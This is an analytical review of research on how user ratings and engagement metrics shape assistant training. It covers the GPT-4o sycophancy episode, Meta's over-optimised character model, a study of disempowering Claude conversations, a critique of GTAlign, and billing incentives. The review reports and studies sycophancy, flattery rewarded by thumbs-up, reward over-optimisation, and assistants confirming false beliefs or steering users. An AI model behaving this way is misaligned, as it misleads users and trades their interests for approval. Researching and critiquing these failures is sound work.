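The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. User approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the two shared an error, as a gold model and its proxy can. Users also helped to reveal the problem after the full release. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

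In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. In the longer account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to block releases over behavioural faults even when A/B tests look good, and it planned an optional early testing phase. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

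### What Meta found in users' reactions

Meta studied user signals in more detail while developing the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The researchers judged success by engagement, which has commercial value to a provider but isn't the same as user welfare. Their breadth measure reflects how regularly people used the characters, and their depth measure reflects how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all.

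Nie and colleagues trained their main reward model on annotators' comparisons. They also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, for example by giving it a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions correlated highly with the main model's scores and produced similar win rates between versions. But the researchers found four biases that made the models of user reactions unsuitable to optimise directly.

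The first bias is that users often rate a concrete answer but not the clarifying question that came before it. Suppose 2% of clarifying questions receive a thumbs-up, compared with 20% of recommendations given immediately and 30% of those given after a question. A model that scores each reply separately would rank the immediate recommendation above the question, even though asking leads to an answer that users like more. At Meta, this bias made the thumbs-up model favour wordy replies over clarifying questions.

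Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattering remarks and phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The model can then learn to associate approval with this language, even when users were approving of the earlier help. Nie and colleagues compare this bias to the GPT-4o episode.

The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation. It can also rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed before the reply. A bias that affects every possible reply to a message equally doesn't change which reply scores highest, but it lets a model predict ratings well while learning little about the replies. The model's accuracy then overstates how well it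 can choose between them.

More data wouldn't remove these biases, though it can reduce the effect of random disagreement. In a separate test at Meta, training on individual annotators' choices raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when it was tested on other individual choices, but from 66.8% to 71.0% when it was tested only on pairs where three annotators agreed. The reward model had learned more from the noisy choices than the first test showed.

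Version 12 showed the danger of optimising too hard. In its A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised them by 4.5% and 18.2%. One of Meta's reward models, trained on conversations with the public, had scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but another, trained on internal conversations, had done so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

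They now aim for a win rate of about 60% under their own reward models and treat anything above 65% as a warning. They use the user-signal models only to help select training examples, and no longer consider them suitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. The failure of version 12 was one reason for this, but that failure doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data.

The over-optimisation also counted as a failure only because engagement fell. If it had kept people chatting for longer while leaving them worse off, it would have counted as a success in Meta's A/B test.

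### Approval in conversations that may harm the user

Sharma and colleagues studied real use of Claude for evidence of whether people approve of conversations that work against their own interests. Transcripts seldom show a user's values or what the user did afterwards, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user in the sense defined earlier.

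The researchers looked for three forms of distortion. In reality distortion, the assistant might confirm a delusion or state a guess about someone's motives as fact. In value-judgement distortion, the user lets the assistant make moral judgements for her, for example by repeatedly asking whether her partner is a bad person. In action distortion, she lets it make personal decisions for her, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a scale from none to severe.

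Severe reality distortion potential was rare, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two forms was rarer still. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the 0.076% rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

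Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had above-average thumbs-up rates for all three forms. The results for apparent actual harm were more revealing:

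| Sign of actual harm in the conversation | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| User adopts a false belief | Above average |
| User makes a value judgement that isn't her own | Well below average |
| User acts against her own values | Well below average |

Signs of the last two often included expressions of regret, so these users had noticed that something was wrong. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually hasn't noticed that it is false. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users recognise but not harm that depends on their failing to recognise it.

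This evidence has important limits. A thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, so a user might have been rating an hour of useful help rather than the one reply that misled her. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. People who bring personal troubles to an assistant may rate any warm reply highly. The pattern held in every subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it, but differences between users might.

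The people who rate conversations may not be typical users either. The grading was also imperfect, although more than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. The study covered only Claude, and other assistants may attract different users and behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage such replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering behaviour, for instance by asking it to confirm a doubtful claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness selected the best from n of those replies. The share of selected replies that were disempowering did not change substantially as n grew.

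This result is more encouraging than the thumbs-up data because selecting with this reward model didn't make the problem much worse, though it didn't make it much better either. Best-of-32 is fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, and reinforcement learning could move a policy further. The conversations were artificial, and the LLM judge sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

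### Experiments on flattery and personal advice

Experiments can show whether an assistant's behaviour changes people, which ratings collected in ordinary use cannot. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and others, which found that talking to a sycophantic model made people in real conflicts less willing to repair the relationship. Part of that harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who does not rate the assistant's answers.

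They also cite two 2025 randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to people's psychosocial health or well-being. According to the title of the second, people readily followed an assistant's personal advice but it did not improve their well-being. So accepting advice, or coming back for more, is weak evidence that the advice helped. Likewise, in the experiment on clarifying questions discussed earlier, the more satisfied group accepted more faulty answers.

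### Is it paternalistic to discount a rating?

A developer who distrusts ratings needs some other standard, which could easily become the developer's own idea of what is good for people. The assistant might then lecture the student about spending money on games, and the developer might ignore her thumbs-down and count the conversation as a success. Users often have good reason to dislike moralising and needless refusals. Meta tracked both as faults in its characters, and in tests based on public conversations it reduced needless refusals from over 20% to under 5%.

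Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern. They argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its judgement for theirs can disempower them even when this is meant to help. They make an exception for acute crises, where they think immediate safety should come before empowerment. They do not regard deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer, which would make the ratings harder to dismiss as a short-term mistake.

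But many of the failures described here involve facts the user lacked, and supplying them doesn't override her values. Someone who approves of a false booking confirmation wants a booking, and wouldn't approve if she knew it had failed. The assistant can respect the student's choice of a gaming laptop by telling her about the three-hour battery and then, if she still wants one, helping her find a good one. She may rate that reply lower than one that praises her taste. The lower rating shows that she enjoyed the reply less, which matters, but not that it served her worse.

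Following ratings can also mean ignoring some of the user's wishes, which the objection overlooks. The same student might click thumbs-up today and regret the purchase next month, and both reactions reflect her preferences. A developer who trains only on the thumbs-up counts one and ignores the other, mostly because the thumbs-up is easier to collect. Rewards based on later outcomes would try to include her regret too.

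Ratings are most reliable when users can see what they are judging. A student knows whether an answer's tone annoyed her, whether it was too long to read on her phone and whether its code ran. Her thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the assistant gave her accurate figures about batteries or judged her absent flatmate fairly. Developers can measure how well ratings track quality by having experts check a random sample of answers, then comparing users' approval rates for good and bad answers to each kind of request. They would need to repeat the check after each round of training, because an assistant optimised for approval may have learned to win it with worse answers.

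## Does treating the conversation as a game help the user?

A student who expects a careless answer has little reason to write a careful request, and an assistant can do little with a careless request. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Its method, Game-Theoretic Alignment, trains an assistant to write out a table of payoffs before it replies, then pick the reply that is best for itself and the user together. This is meant to stop assistants from asking for clarification when a request is already clear, or reasoning at length when the user wants something short.

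By the paper's own measures, the method improves the joint result but usually leaves the user worse off than training on user welfare alone.

### The game and its equilibrium

In the game, the student can make her request vague ("recommend a laptop") or detailed (with a budget and a purpose). The assistant can answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or answer and add a question. The added question doesn't ask what she meant. It extends the conversation, for example by offering the answer in another format. The paper gives these example payoffs, with the user's first:

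| | Direct answer | Answer and question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Detailed request | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best response to the other's. If the student makes a vague request, the assistant does best to answer directly, which gives it 1 instead of 0. If the request is detailed, the assistant does best to answer and add a question, which gives it 3 instead of 1. The student does best with a vague request if the assistant answers directly (1 against 0) or answers and adds a question (4 against 3), and with a detailed request if the assistant asks for clarification (2 against 1).

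Only a vague request followed by a direct answer passes both tests, and it gives each side a payoff of 1. A detailed request followed by an answer and a question would give each side 3, but that isn't an equilibrium, because the student could then get 4 by making the request vague.

Letting the players randomise adds no equilibria. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between its first two options, it averages 0.5 against a vague request and 2 against a detailed one, more than the 0 and 1 it gets from clarifying. So it never clarifies in equilibrium, and the student then always does better by being vague.

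### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Zhu and colleagues call this a classic prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two suspects each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if neither had.

Neither player has a choice that is always best. The student does worse by being vague when the assistant asks a clarifying question, and the assistant does worse by answering directly when the student makes a detailed request. In the table, only the student has an incentive to abandon the outcome worth 3 to both, although according to the paper both players do. The assistant would drop from 3 to 1 by abandoning it. So trust is a problem on only one side, because the assistant would do its part if it could count on the student to do hers.

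Taking turns can solve a one-sided problem but not a prisoner's dilemma, where the second player betrays the first whatever the first does. An assistant reads the request before it replies. A student who can predict its replies knows that a vague request will get a direct answer, worth 1 to her, and a detailed one will get an answer and a question, worth 3. She writes the detailed request, and she and the assistant each get 3 without any clarifying question or special training.

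Zhu and colleagues rule out this solution by defining the student's choice as her next message, so the assistant moves first. If it answers directly, she is vague and both get 1. If it asks a clarifying question, she gives details and gets 2, while the assistant still gets 1. The assistant has no reason to prefer either, but the student's gain is a reasonable case for asking, although asking still doesn't produce the outcome worth 3 to both.

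The paper describes a route to that outcome. The assistant asks for clarification, which lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0. The student replies with details, which raises her payoff from 1 to 2. The assistant then answers and adds a question, and both get 3. In a single game, the student could still gain by being vague, but the prospect of future requests might deter her. If the assistant punished one vague request by giving only direct answers from then on, being vague would gain her 1 now and lose her 2 on every later request. She would then keep giving details if she valued each request at least a third as much as the one before. GTAlign doesn't train the assistant to make such a threat, and few providers would want it to.

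These conclusions depend on illustrative numbers, and the paper describes the table as a simplified abstraction. If a vague request earned the student only 2 when the assistant answered and asked, perhaps because the assistant had to guess her budget, the outcome worth 3 to both would be a second equilibrium. To reach it, each side would only need to expect the other to do its part.

### How the assistant fills in its own payoffs

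GTAlign's assistant writes every reply in four parts:

1. Reasoning. In two to five sentences without numbers, it considers how each of its three options would affect things like accuracy, the user's time and computing cost.
2. Payoffs. It fills in a table like the one above, with numbers roughly between −5 and 5.
3. Analysis. It discards any outcome that another outcome beats for one side without being worse for the other, then picks the best of the rest.
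4. Response. It carries out its choice. This is the part that the user reads.

The third step looks for the best joint outcome, as if the user would go along with it, rather than for an equilibrium. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues define "best" as the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs (the square root of their product), but their training prompt, printed in an appendix, instructs the assistant to maximise the sum. The two rules can lead to different choices. For a vague request in the example table, the sum is highest for answering and asking (4 + 0), while the geometric mean is highest for a direct answer, because any payoff of 0 makes the product 0. The prompt also allows negative payoffs, for which a geometric mean makes no sense, since −2 for each side would score as well as +2 for each.

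The prompt also has the assistant classify the message the user has already sent as clear or vague, whereas the paper's game is about her next message. If she has already moved, the assistant doesn't need to predict how she will respond to its behaviour and is only comparing three ways to reply. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* puts methods that maximise a combined welfare score in its "non-game" category, and GTAlign's training objective fits that description.

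Nothing in the training checks the payoffs against what users want. The table's score depends on whether the assistant read the best option off its own table correctly, as judged by an LLM, and on whether the user's and the assistant's payoffs for an outcome differ. Zhu and colleagues added the second requirement because models had started giving both sides equal payoffs everywhere, which they say makes it impossible to tell cooperation from conflict.

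As worded, the rule would penalise the paper's own example, where the payoffs are equal in two of the six cells, including the one GTAlign is supposed to reach. It would also penalise an assistant whose only goal was to serve its user, as in the assistance games described earlier, where Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the user and the assistant the same payoff by design.

### What the reward counts as welfare

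The payoffs in the table guide the assistant's choice, but training uses a separate reward calculated from the finished reply. It combines a score for the user, $U$, and one for the model, $L$:

$$U=0.5\,Q+0.2\,H_U+0.3\,S,\qquad L=0.4\,Q+0.2\,H_L+0.2\,F+0.2\,M,\qquad W=\sqrt{UL}.$$

$Q$ is the answer's quality, which a judge or answer key determines. $H_U$ and $H_L$ reward suitable lengths, from 100 to 1,000 tokens for the user and 500 to 1,500 for the model. $S$ falls when long reasoning makes the user wait. $F$ rewards keeping to the four-part format, and $M$ is the score for the payoff table. $W$ is the joint welfare that GTAlign maximises.

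"Model welfare" is a misleading name for $L$, which is mostly a second measure of the answer, with the other 40% for format and payoff analysis. It has nothing to do with whether a model can be well or badly off, and it includes neither the provider's revenue nor its computing bill, except indirectly through length.

These weights imply some odd trade-offs. Two replies with ideal length and reasoning can both score $W=0.77$ even though one answer is perfect and the other is only half as good. The perfect answer lacks the four parts and the payoff table, so $U=1$ and $L=0.6$. The other reply has both, so $U=0.75$ and $L=0.8$. A tidy payoff analysis, which the student never reads, therefore adds as much to the reward as half the quality of her answer.

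The length ranges can also work against the user. A perfect 200-token laptop recommendation is within the user's range but too short for the model's. If a length outside a range earns nothing, the recommendation has a joint welfare of 0.89, and lengthening it to 600 tokens raises its joint welfare to 1.

Zhu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it treats both sides alike, rises when either side gains, and falls to zero if either side gets nothing. They compare it with the ordinary average, which lets a large gain for one side offset a loss to the other, and with the minimum, which counts only the worse-off side.

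| | Answer A (U = 0.90, L = 0.32) | Answer B (U = 0.55, L = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.32 | 0.55 |

B scores slightly higher than A on the geometric mean. The paper defends this kind of result as fair, and that argument is sound when the neglected side is the user. But the neglected side in answer A is a formatting score, and leaving out a payoff table isn't unfair to anyone.

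The harmonic mean, $2UL/(U+L)$, also meets the three requirements, so they don't single out the geometric mean either. Counting $L$ at all matters more than which formula we use.

### Joint welfare rises while user welfare falls

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 3,000 factual questions (some ambiguous) from Ambig-QA, 3,000 harmful and harmless requests from WildGuard, 2,000 hard mathematics problems, and 1,000 writing tasks based on articles from the website Medium. They kept a tenth of each set for testing. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, served as the judge.

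They first tried training a model directly on classic games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a bargaining game. The rewards never stabilised, and the effect on mathematics tests was small and erratic, so they made the analysis part of each reply instead.

The baselines included the original model, a version fine-tuned on sample replies from larger models, and three versions trained by reinforcement learning on other rewards: $U$ alone, $L$ alone, and the average of the two. The comparison with $U$ alone is the most informative about whether the game helps the user.

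| | User welfare, trained on U | User welfare, GTAlign | Joint welfare, trained on U | Joint welfare, GTAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.558 | 0.590 |
| Ambig-QA | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| WildGuard | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.550 | 0.714 |

GTAlign had the highest joint welfare on every dataset, beating the best baseline by an average of 7.2%. But user welfare was lower than with user-only training on three of the four datasets, and its average fell from 0.58 to 0.54. On Ambig-QA, joint welfare rose by 0.125 while user welfare fell by 0.079, so a developer who looked only at the joint score would have missed the loss to users.

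Some of this is to be expected, since training directly on a measure should usually raise it more than training on something else. But GTAlign had higher user welfare on all four datasets than the versions trained on $L$ alone or on the average of $U$ and $L$, though its lead over the averaged version on WildGuard was only 0.002. So if a developer has to include something like $L$, these results favour multiplying over averaging.

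GTAlign's answers scored higher on quality than the user-trained version's throughout, even where its user welfare was lower. The gap was 0.02 on Ambig-QA and 0.26 on WildGuard, where GTAlign offered a safe alternative to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 64% for the user-trained version. GTAlign lost user welfare on the other half of $U$, the scores for length and reasoning. On WildGuard, its visible answers averaged about 2,300 tokens, above the user's limit of 1,000, while the user-trained version's averaged almost exactly 1,000. On Ambig-QA, GTAlign's reasoning and visible answers were both shorter on average than the user-trained version's, so the published lengths don't explain its loss there.

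Many developers would accept longer replies in exchange for better handling of harmful requests. Those developers disagree with the paper's weights for user welfare. They could justify their choice by giving quality more weight in $U$, without a game or a score for the model.

Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with these averages. Zhu and colleagues report that GTAlign matched or beat the user-trained version on both $U$ and $L$ for 252 of 298 WildGuard questions. For GTAlign's average user welfare to still be 0.129 lower, its user welfare on the other 46 questions would have to average more than 0.8 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1.

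### How much of the gain is formatting?

The user-trained version was not rewarded for keeping to the four-part format, and its format scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, compared with 0.98 to 1 for GTAlign. Since format makes up a fifth of $L$, this difference alone gives GTAlign a large advantage in joint welfare.

We can estimate how large by giving the user-trained version full marks for format and changing nothing else. The figures in the table below are geometric means of the average $U$ and the average $L$, so they differ slightly from the published ones. We also assume that the published format scores are the ones used to calculate $L$.

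| | Trained on U | Trained on U, with full marks for format | GTAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Writing | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Ambig-QA | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| WildGuard | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On this estimate, almost all of GTAlign's lead in joint welfare over user-only training comes from the reward for writing in the format that GTAlign requires.

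The format could still be useful if writing out the payoffs led to better answers. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version with the same rewards for quality, length and reasoning but no payoff analysis, which would have tested this. The nearest evidence is mixed. On Ambig-QA, the user-trained version mostly abandoned the format and still responded appropriately to 91.3% of questions, compared with GTAlign's 93.0%. On WildGuard, the figures were 81.3% and 97.3%, but the version trained on the average of $U$ and $L$ also reached 94.3%, so the geometric mean can't explain most of that gap.

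GTAlign also beat the best baseline on three datasets it hadn't trained on, by 10.5% in joint welfare and 7.4% in answer quality. Nearly all of the gain in quality came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.50. On ambiguous questions within longer conversations, the user-trained version gave slightly better answers (0.83 against 0.82). The paper doesn't report user welfare separately for these datasets.

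The paper argues that conventional training often fails to maximise user welfare, but its experiments compare four hand-written formulas with each other. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the experiments can't show whether GTAlign would serve users better than ordinary RLHF.

### One judge and three raters

Qwen3-32B wrote much of the sample data for fine-tuning and supplied most of the quality scores in both training and testing. Any kind of answer that it overrates would therefore score highly in both. The KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001, offered little protection against this. At the theoretical optimum, a difference of 0.01 in reward would multiply the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000, although training is unlikely to reach that optimum in 150 steps.

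The instructions to the judge also limit what the scores can show. For Ambig-QA, the judge receives the question, a label saying whether it is ambiguous, and the reply, but not the correct answer. If the question is ambiguous, the reply gets full marks for asking a clarifying question or for covering several interpretations. A useful question and a pointless one can therefore earn the same score. GTAlign's quality score of 0.92 on this dataset means that it usually gave the right kind of reply, but doesn't measure how many of its facts were right.

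Training also stops after the assistant's reply, and no real or simulated user answers its clarifying questions. In the paper's game, a detailed reply to such a question leads to a better answer. Because this exchange never happens in training, GTAlign's reward counts neither the value of the better answer nor the user's effort in replying.

The paper gives conflicting scoring rules for replies to harmful requests. The main text gives the top score to replies that redirect the user to something safe. The judge's printed instructions describe these replies as the preferred behaviour but score them 0.5, while plain refusals score 1. Unless the training code swaps the two scores, training rewards plain refusals more than safe redirection.

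Zhu and colleagues also asked three people to rate answers from 1 to 5, using 20 questions from each dataset. GTAlign averaged 4.15, the fine-tuned version 3.73 and the original model 3.46. GTAlign's 11.3% gain over the fine-tuned version is the paper's main human evidence. But the study left out the version trained on user welfare, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the joint objective.

The raters' scores for the original model were also much higher than the judge's. They gave its Ambig-QA answers an average of 4.00 out of 5, while its quality score on that dataset was 0.11 out of 1. On mathematics, they gave it 3.70, though it solved 17% of the test problems. Perhaps the 20 sampled questions were unusually easy, or the raters were judging how the answers read. Either way, their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well the answers would have served someone who relied on them.

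The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between these ratings and joint welfare, and concludes that joint welfare reflects what people experience. But user welfare and answer quality also rose from the original model to GTAlign, so they might predict the ratings just as well, and the paper gives no correlation for either.

In defence of their weights, Zhu and colleagues varied each one by 0.1 and found that the results changed little. Their measure was the share of answers that reach the best available trade-off between $U$ and $L$, which was 58.2% with the chosen weights. The tables list some sets of weights twice, with different results each time. For user welfare, these were:

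| Weights for quality, length and reasoning | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 59.0% | 56.9% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Two sets of weights for model welfare also appear twice, with gaps of 0.3 and 1.5 points. If these are separate training runs, chance alone can move the result by almost 3 points, as much as most of the changes in weights did. The tests therefore can't show that the chosen weights are particularly good, though they don't suggest that the weights are bad. Zhu and colleagues never tried setting the weights for format and payoff analysis to zero, which would have tested whether the game contributes anything.

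Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small assistant and one judge, that the assistant solves its own payoff table without an external program, and that social welfare needs a more rigorous definition. They last revised the paper in November 2025 and haven't released a larger trial since. The August 2026 survey of game-theoretic alignment doesn't cite their paper.

### Changing the payoffs while the assistant answers

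Because the assistant writes its payoffs down before it chooses, a provider can pause it, change the numbers and let it continue. Zhu and colleagues propose this as a way to adapt an assistant to different pricing without retraining it. They assume that under a flat subscription, the provider prefers short replies, which use less computing power, and users don't mind either way. When users pay per token, they prefer short replies, but the provider earns more from long ones.

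Suppose the assistant is about to reply to the student's vague request under a subscription and writes the payoffs in the first row below. The provider then switches to charging per token and subtracts the student's expected bill from her payoffs. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Direct answer | Answer and question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs to student and assistant | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.4, 1.7 | 2.6, 1.8 |
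| Total | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Student's token bill | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Total after the edit | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The best option changes from a clarifying question to a direct answer. The paper shows a real reply changing the same way. It doesn't report how often such edits work, and it warns that sudden changes to the payoffs could make the assistant behave erratically. The judge found that GTAlign usually named the right option for its table, scoring it 0.90 to 0.96, but gave full marks to any analysis that named one correct option, even alongside wrong ones.

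An edit like this accounts for a charge the student really pays, but the same tool could also work against her. If the provider gains from longer conversations, it can add 0.5 to the assistant's payoff for answering and asking. That option's total rises to 4.6, so the assistant chooses it over the clarifying question, and the student gets 2.4 instead of 2.6. The research group's public code, ulab-uiuc's *GTAlign*, includes a script for making such changes.

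Zhu and colleagues recognise this danger, but reply that an explicit payoff table is easier to audit than a bias hidden in a model's parameters. They also argue that the geometric mean protects users, because joint welfare approaches zero when users' welfare does.

The second safeguard is weak. The geometric mean falls steeply only when the user gets almost nothing, and a provider can take a lot from her before that happens. The geometric mean also applies to the training reward, whereas the prompt instructs the assistant to choose by the sum of the payoffs. By that rule, the assistant should prefer an outcome worth 0 to the student and 5 to itself over one worth 2 to each.

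The audit argument is better, since an inspector with access to the original and edited tables could see what the provider had changed. But the student reads only the final response, and the prompt tells the assistant not to mention the payoffs there.

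## What if the provider's interests differ from the user's?

The provider pays an assistant's computing costs and collects the revenue, and both can depend on how much the assistant writes. So even a provider that knew exactly what its users valued might train the assistant to do something else.

### How the business model changes the best length

Take again an answer of $L$ words that is worth $\ln L - L/200$ to the student, so that 200 words suit her best. Suppose each word costs the provider 0.001 in computing, in the same units. The provider also gains $s$ for every unit of net value she receives, because satisfied customers are more likely to stay. Leaving out fixed fees, its payoff under three business models is

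$$\begin{aligned}
\text{flat subscription:}\quad & s\,(\ln L - L/200) - 0.001L\\
\text{per-token billing:}\quad & s\,(\ln L - L/200 - 0.002L) + (0.002-0.001)L\\
\text{advertising:}\quad & s\,(\ln L - L/200) + (0.002-0.001)L.
\end{aligned}$$

With per-token billing, the student pays 0.002 per word (treating a word as one token). With advertising, which here represents any way of earning money from engagement, advertisers pay 0.002 for each word she reads. We find the provider's best length by setting the derivative to zero. For the subscription, this gives $s/L = s/200 + 0.001$, so $L$ is about 133 when $s=0.4$.

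| | Best length for the student | Best for the provider, s = 0.4 | Best for the provider, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | 200 | 133 | 100 |
| Per-token billing | 143 | 222 | 500 |
| Advertising | 200 | 400 | no limit |

The subscription makes answers too short, while advertising and token billing make them too long. Advertising is worse than token billing here because the student doesn't pay for the extra words, so they annoy her less. All three gaps widen when $s$ falls, for instance because she is less likely to leave. If $s$ were 1, both the subscription and token billing would lead to 167 words, the length that maximises the combined value to student and provider.

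$L$ can also stand for the number of words in a whole conversation. The advertising-funded provider then gains from anything that prolongs the conversation, such as ending each answer with another offer of help.

### Slower service and extra computation

Besides length, a provider controls which model handles each request. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a flat subscription in which the provider sends each request to a standard model or to a slower, more expensive reasoning model. If the answer fails, the user can try again or give up. When both models are worth retrying, the provider picks the one with the lower computing cost per solved task, whereas the user wants the one with the shorter wait per solved task. Their interests coincide only if the same model has both the lower cost and the shorter wait.

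A provider that expects to lose little from cancellations can gain by slowing its service down. Suppose each attempt costs it 4 cents and solves a student's problem half the time. If she keeps trying until it works, she needs two attempts on average, which cost the provider 8 cents. If the assistant is so slow that she gives up after one failure, the provider spends only 4 cents, but there is a 50% chance that she abandons the task. Slowing down saves 4 cents on average, so it is profitable if each abandoned task costs the provider less than 8 cents in expected lost subscriptions. Mahmood proves a general version of this result, assuming that users know how the provider routes requests and that each attempt has the same chance of success. The proof shows that the incentive can exist, but it is not evidence that any provider has acted on it.

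Charging for computation can also benefit users if it pays for work that a fixed price would discourage. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) compare these two kinds of pricing for a coding service that writes either one or eight candidate programs and delivers the first to pass some tests. They measured quality, waiting time and computing costs on 106 tasks, then used published prices to calculate what the suppliers would choose. When the service handled one task at a time, writing eight candidates instead of one multiplied the user's bill by 7.7 to 8.7, but the computing cost by only 1.3 to 2.0.

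For one model, Qwen3.8 without its reasoning mode, metered billing led to eight candidates and a fixed price to one. This assumes that the model's developer and the cloud company running it split the revenue equally, and that the fixed price equals the average of the two metered bills. In one run, the eight-candidate service delivered 19 more correct programs than the one-candidate service, but also 8 more wrong ones. Metered billing then gives higher total welfare if a correct program is worth more than about

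$$\$0.10 + 0.42\,d + 2.97\,h,$$

where $d$ is the loss from a wrong program and $h$ is the cost of an hour's wait. If a wrong program costs the user $1 and waiting costs nothing, the threshold is $0.52. If waiting costs $10 an hour, it is about $30, partly because this run processed tasks in batches. Total welfare includes the suppliers' profits, so the user's bill cancels out. A user choosing between the two plans would have to count it.

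Letting users set the amount of reasoning removes some of the conflict. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, which users can change. In the model, the default affects the outcome only if users value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise, they get the amount that is best for them at that price.

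### Bills that users can't check

A provider that charges by the token can also raise its revenue without changing the answer. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the user usually can't tell which split the model produced. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of the answer "Damascus", which a model might generate as two tokens and a provider might bill as four.

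Price competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price 20% below its rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would earn the same from each answer and attract more customers, who would think they were saving money.

Requiring providers to publish the model's token probabilities would make some false reports implausible, but not all. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that looks for ways to split the same answer into more tokens that the model could plausibly have produced. With a small Llama model set to give unusually varied answers, the algorithm inflated the token count by up to 11.2% when the provider allowed unlikely tokens, and by 0.28% when the provider excluded more of them. They prove that if the price of an answer is the sum of its tokens' prices, the only way to remove the incentive to misreport is to charge by the character. Providers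 would still earn more from longer answers. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) instead develops a statistical test for detecting misreported counts.

These papers show that overcharging is possible and profitable. The evidence that providers actually lengthen answers is newer and less certain. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 live services that charge developers by the token and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with hidden padding. The test sends each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction lengthens answers much less if the service is already padding them.

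On four open models, the test wrongly flagged normal service less than 2% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain seven flags. But the live services may differ from those models in ways that resemble padding. The researchers also count as padding any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so a flag doesn't prove intent to overcharge. They cite a separate audit of companies that resell access to models, which found secret model substitutions and billing discrepancies of up to 62.8%.

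### Engagement and stated objectives

Most people who chat with an assistant aren't billed by the token, and for them the provider's interest in engagement may matter more. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user. They describe incentives but don't measure how strongly such targets affect training.

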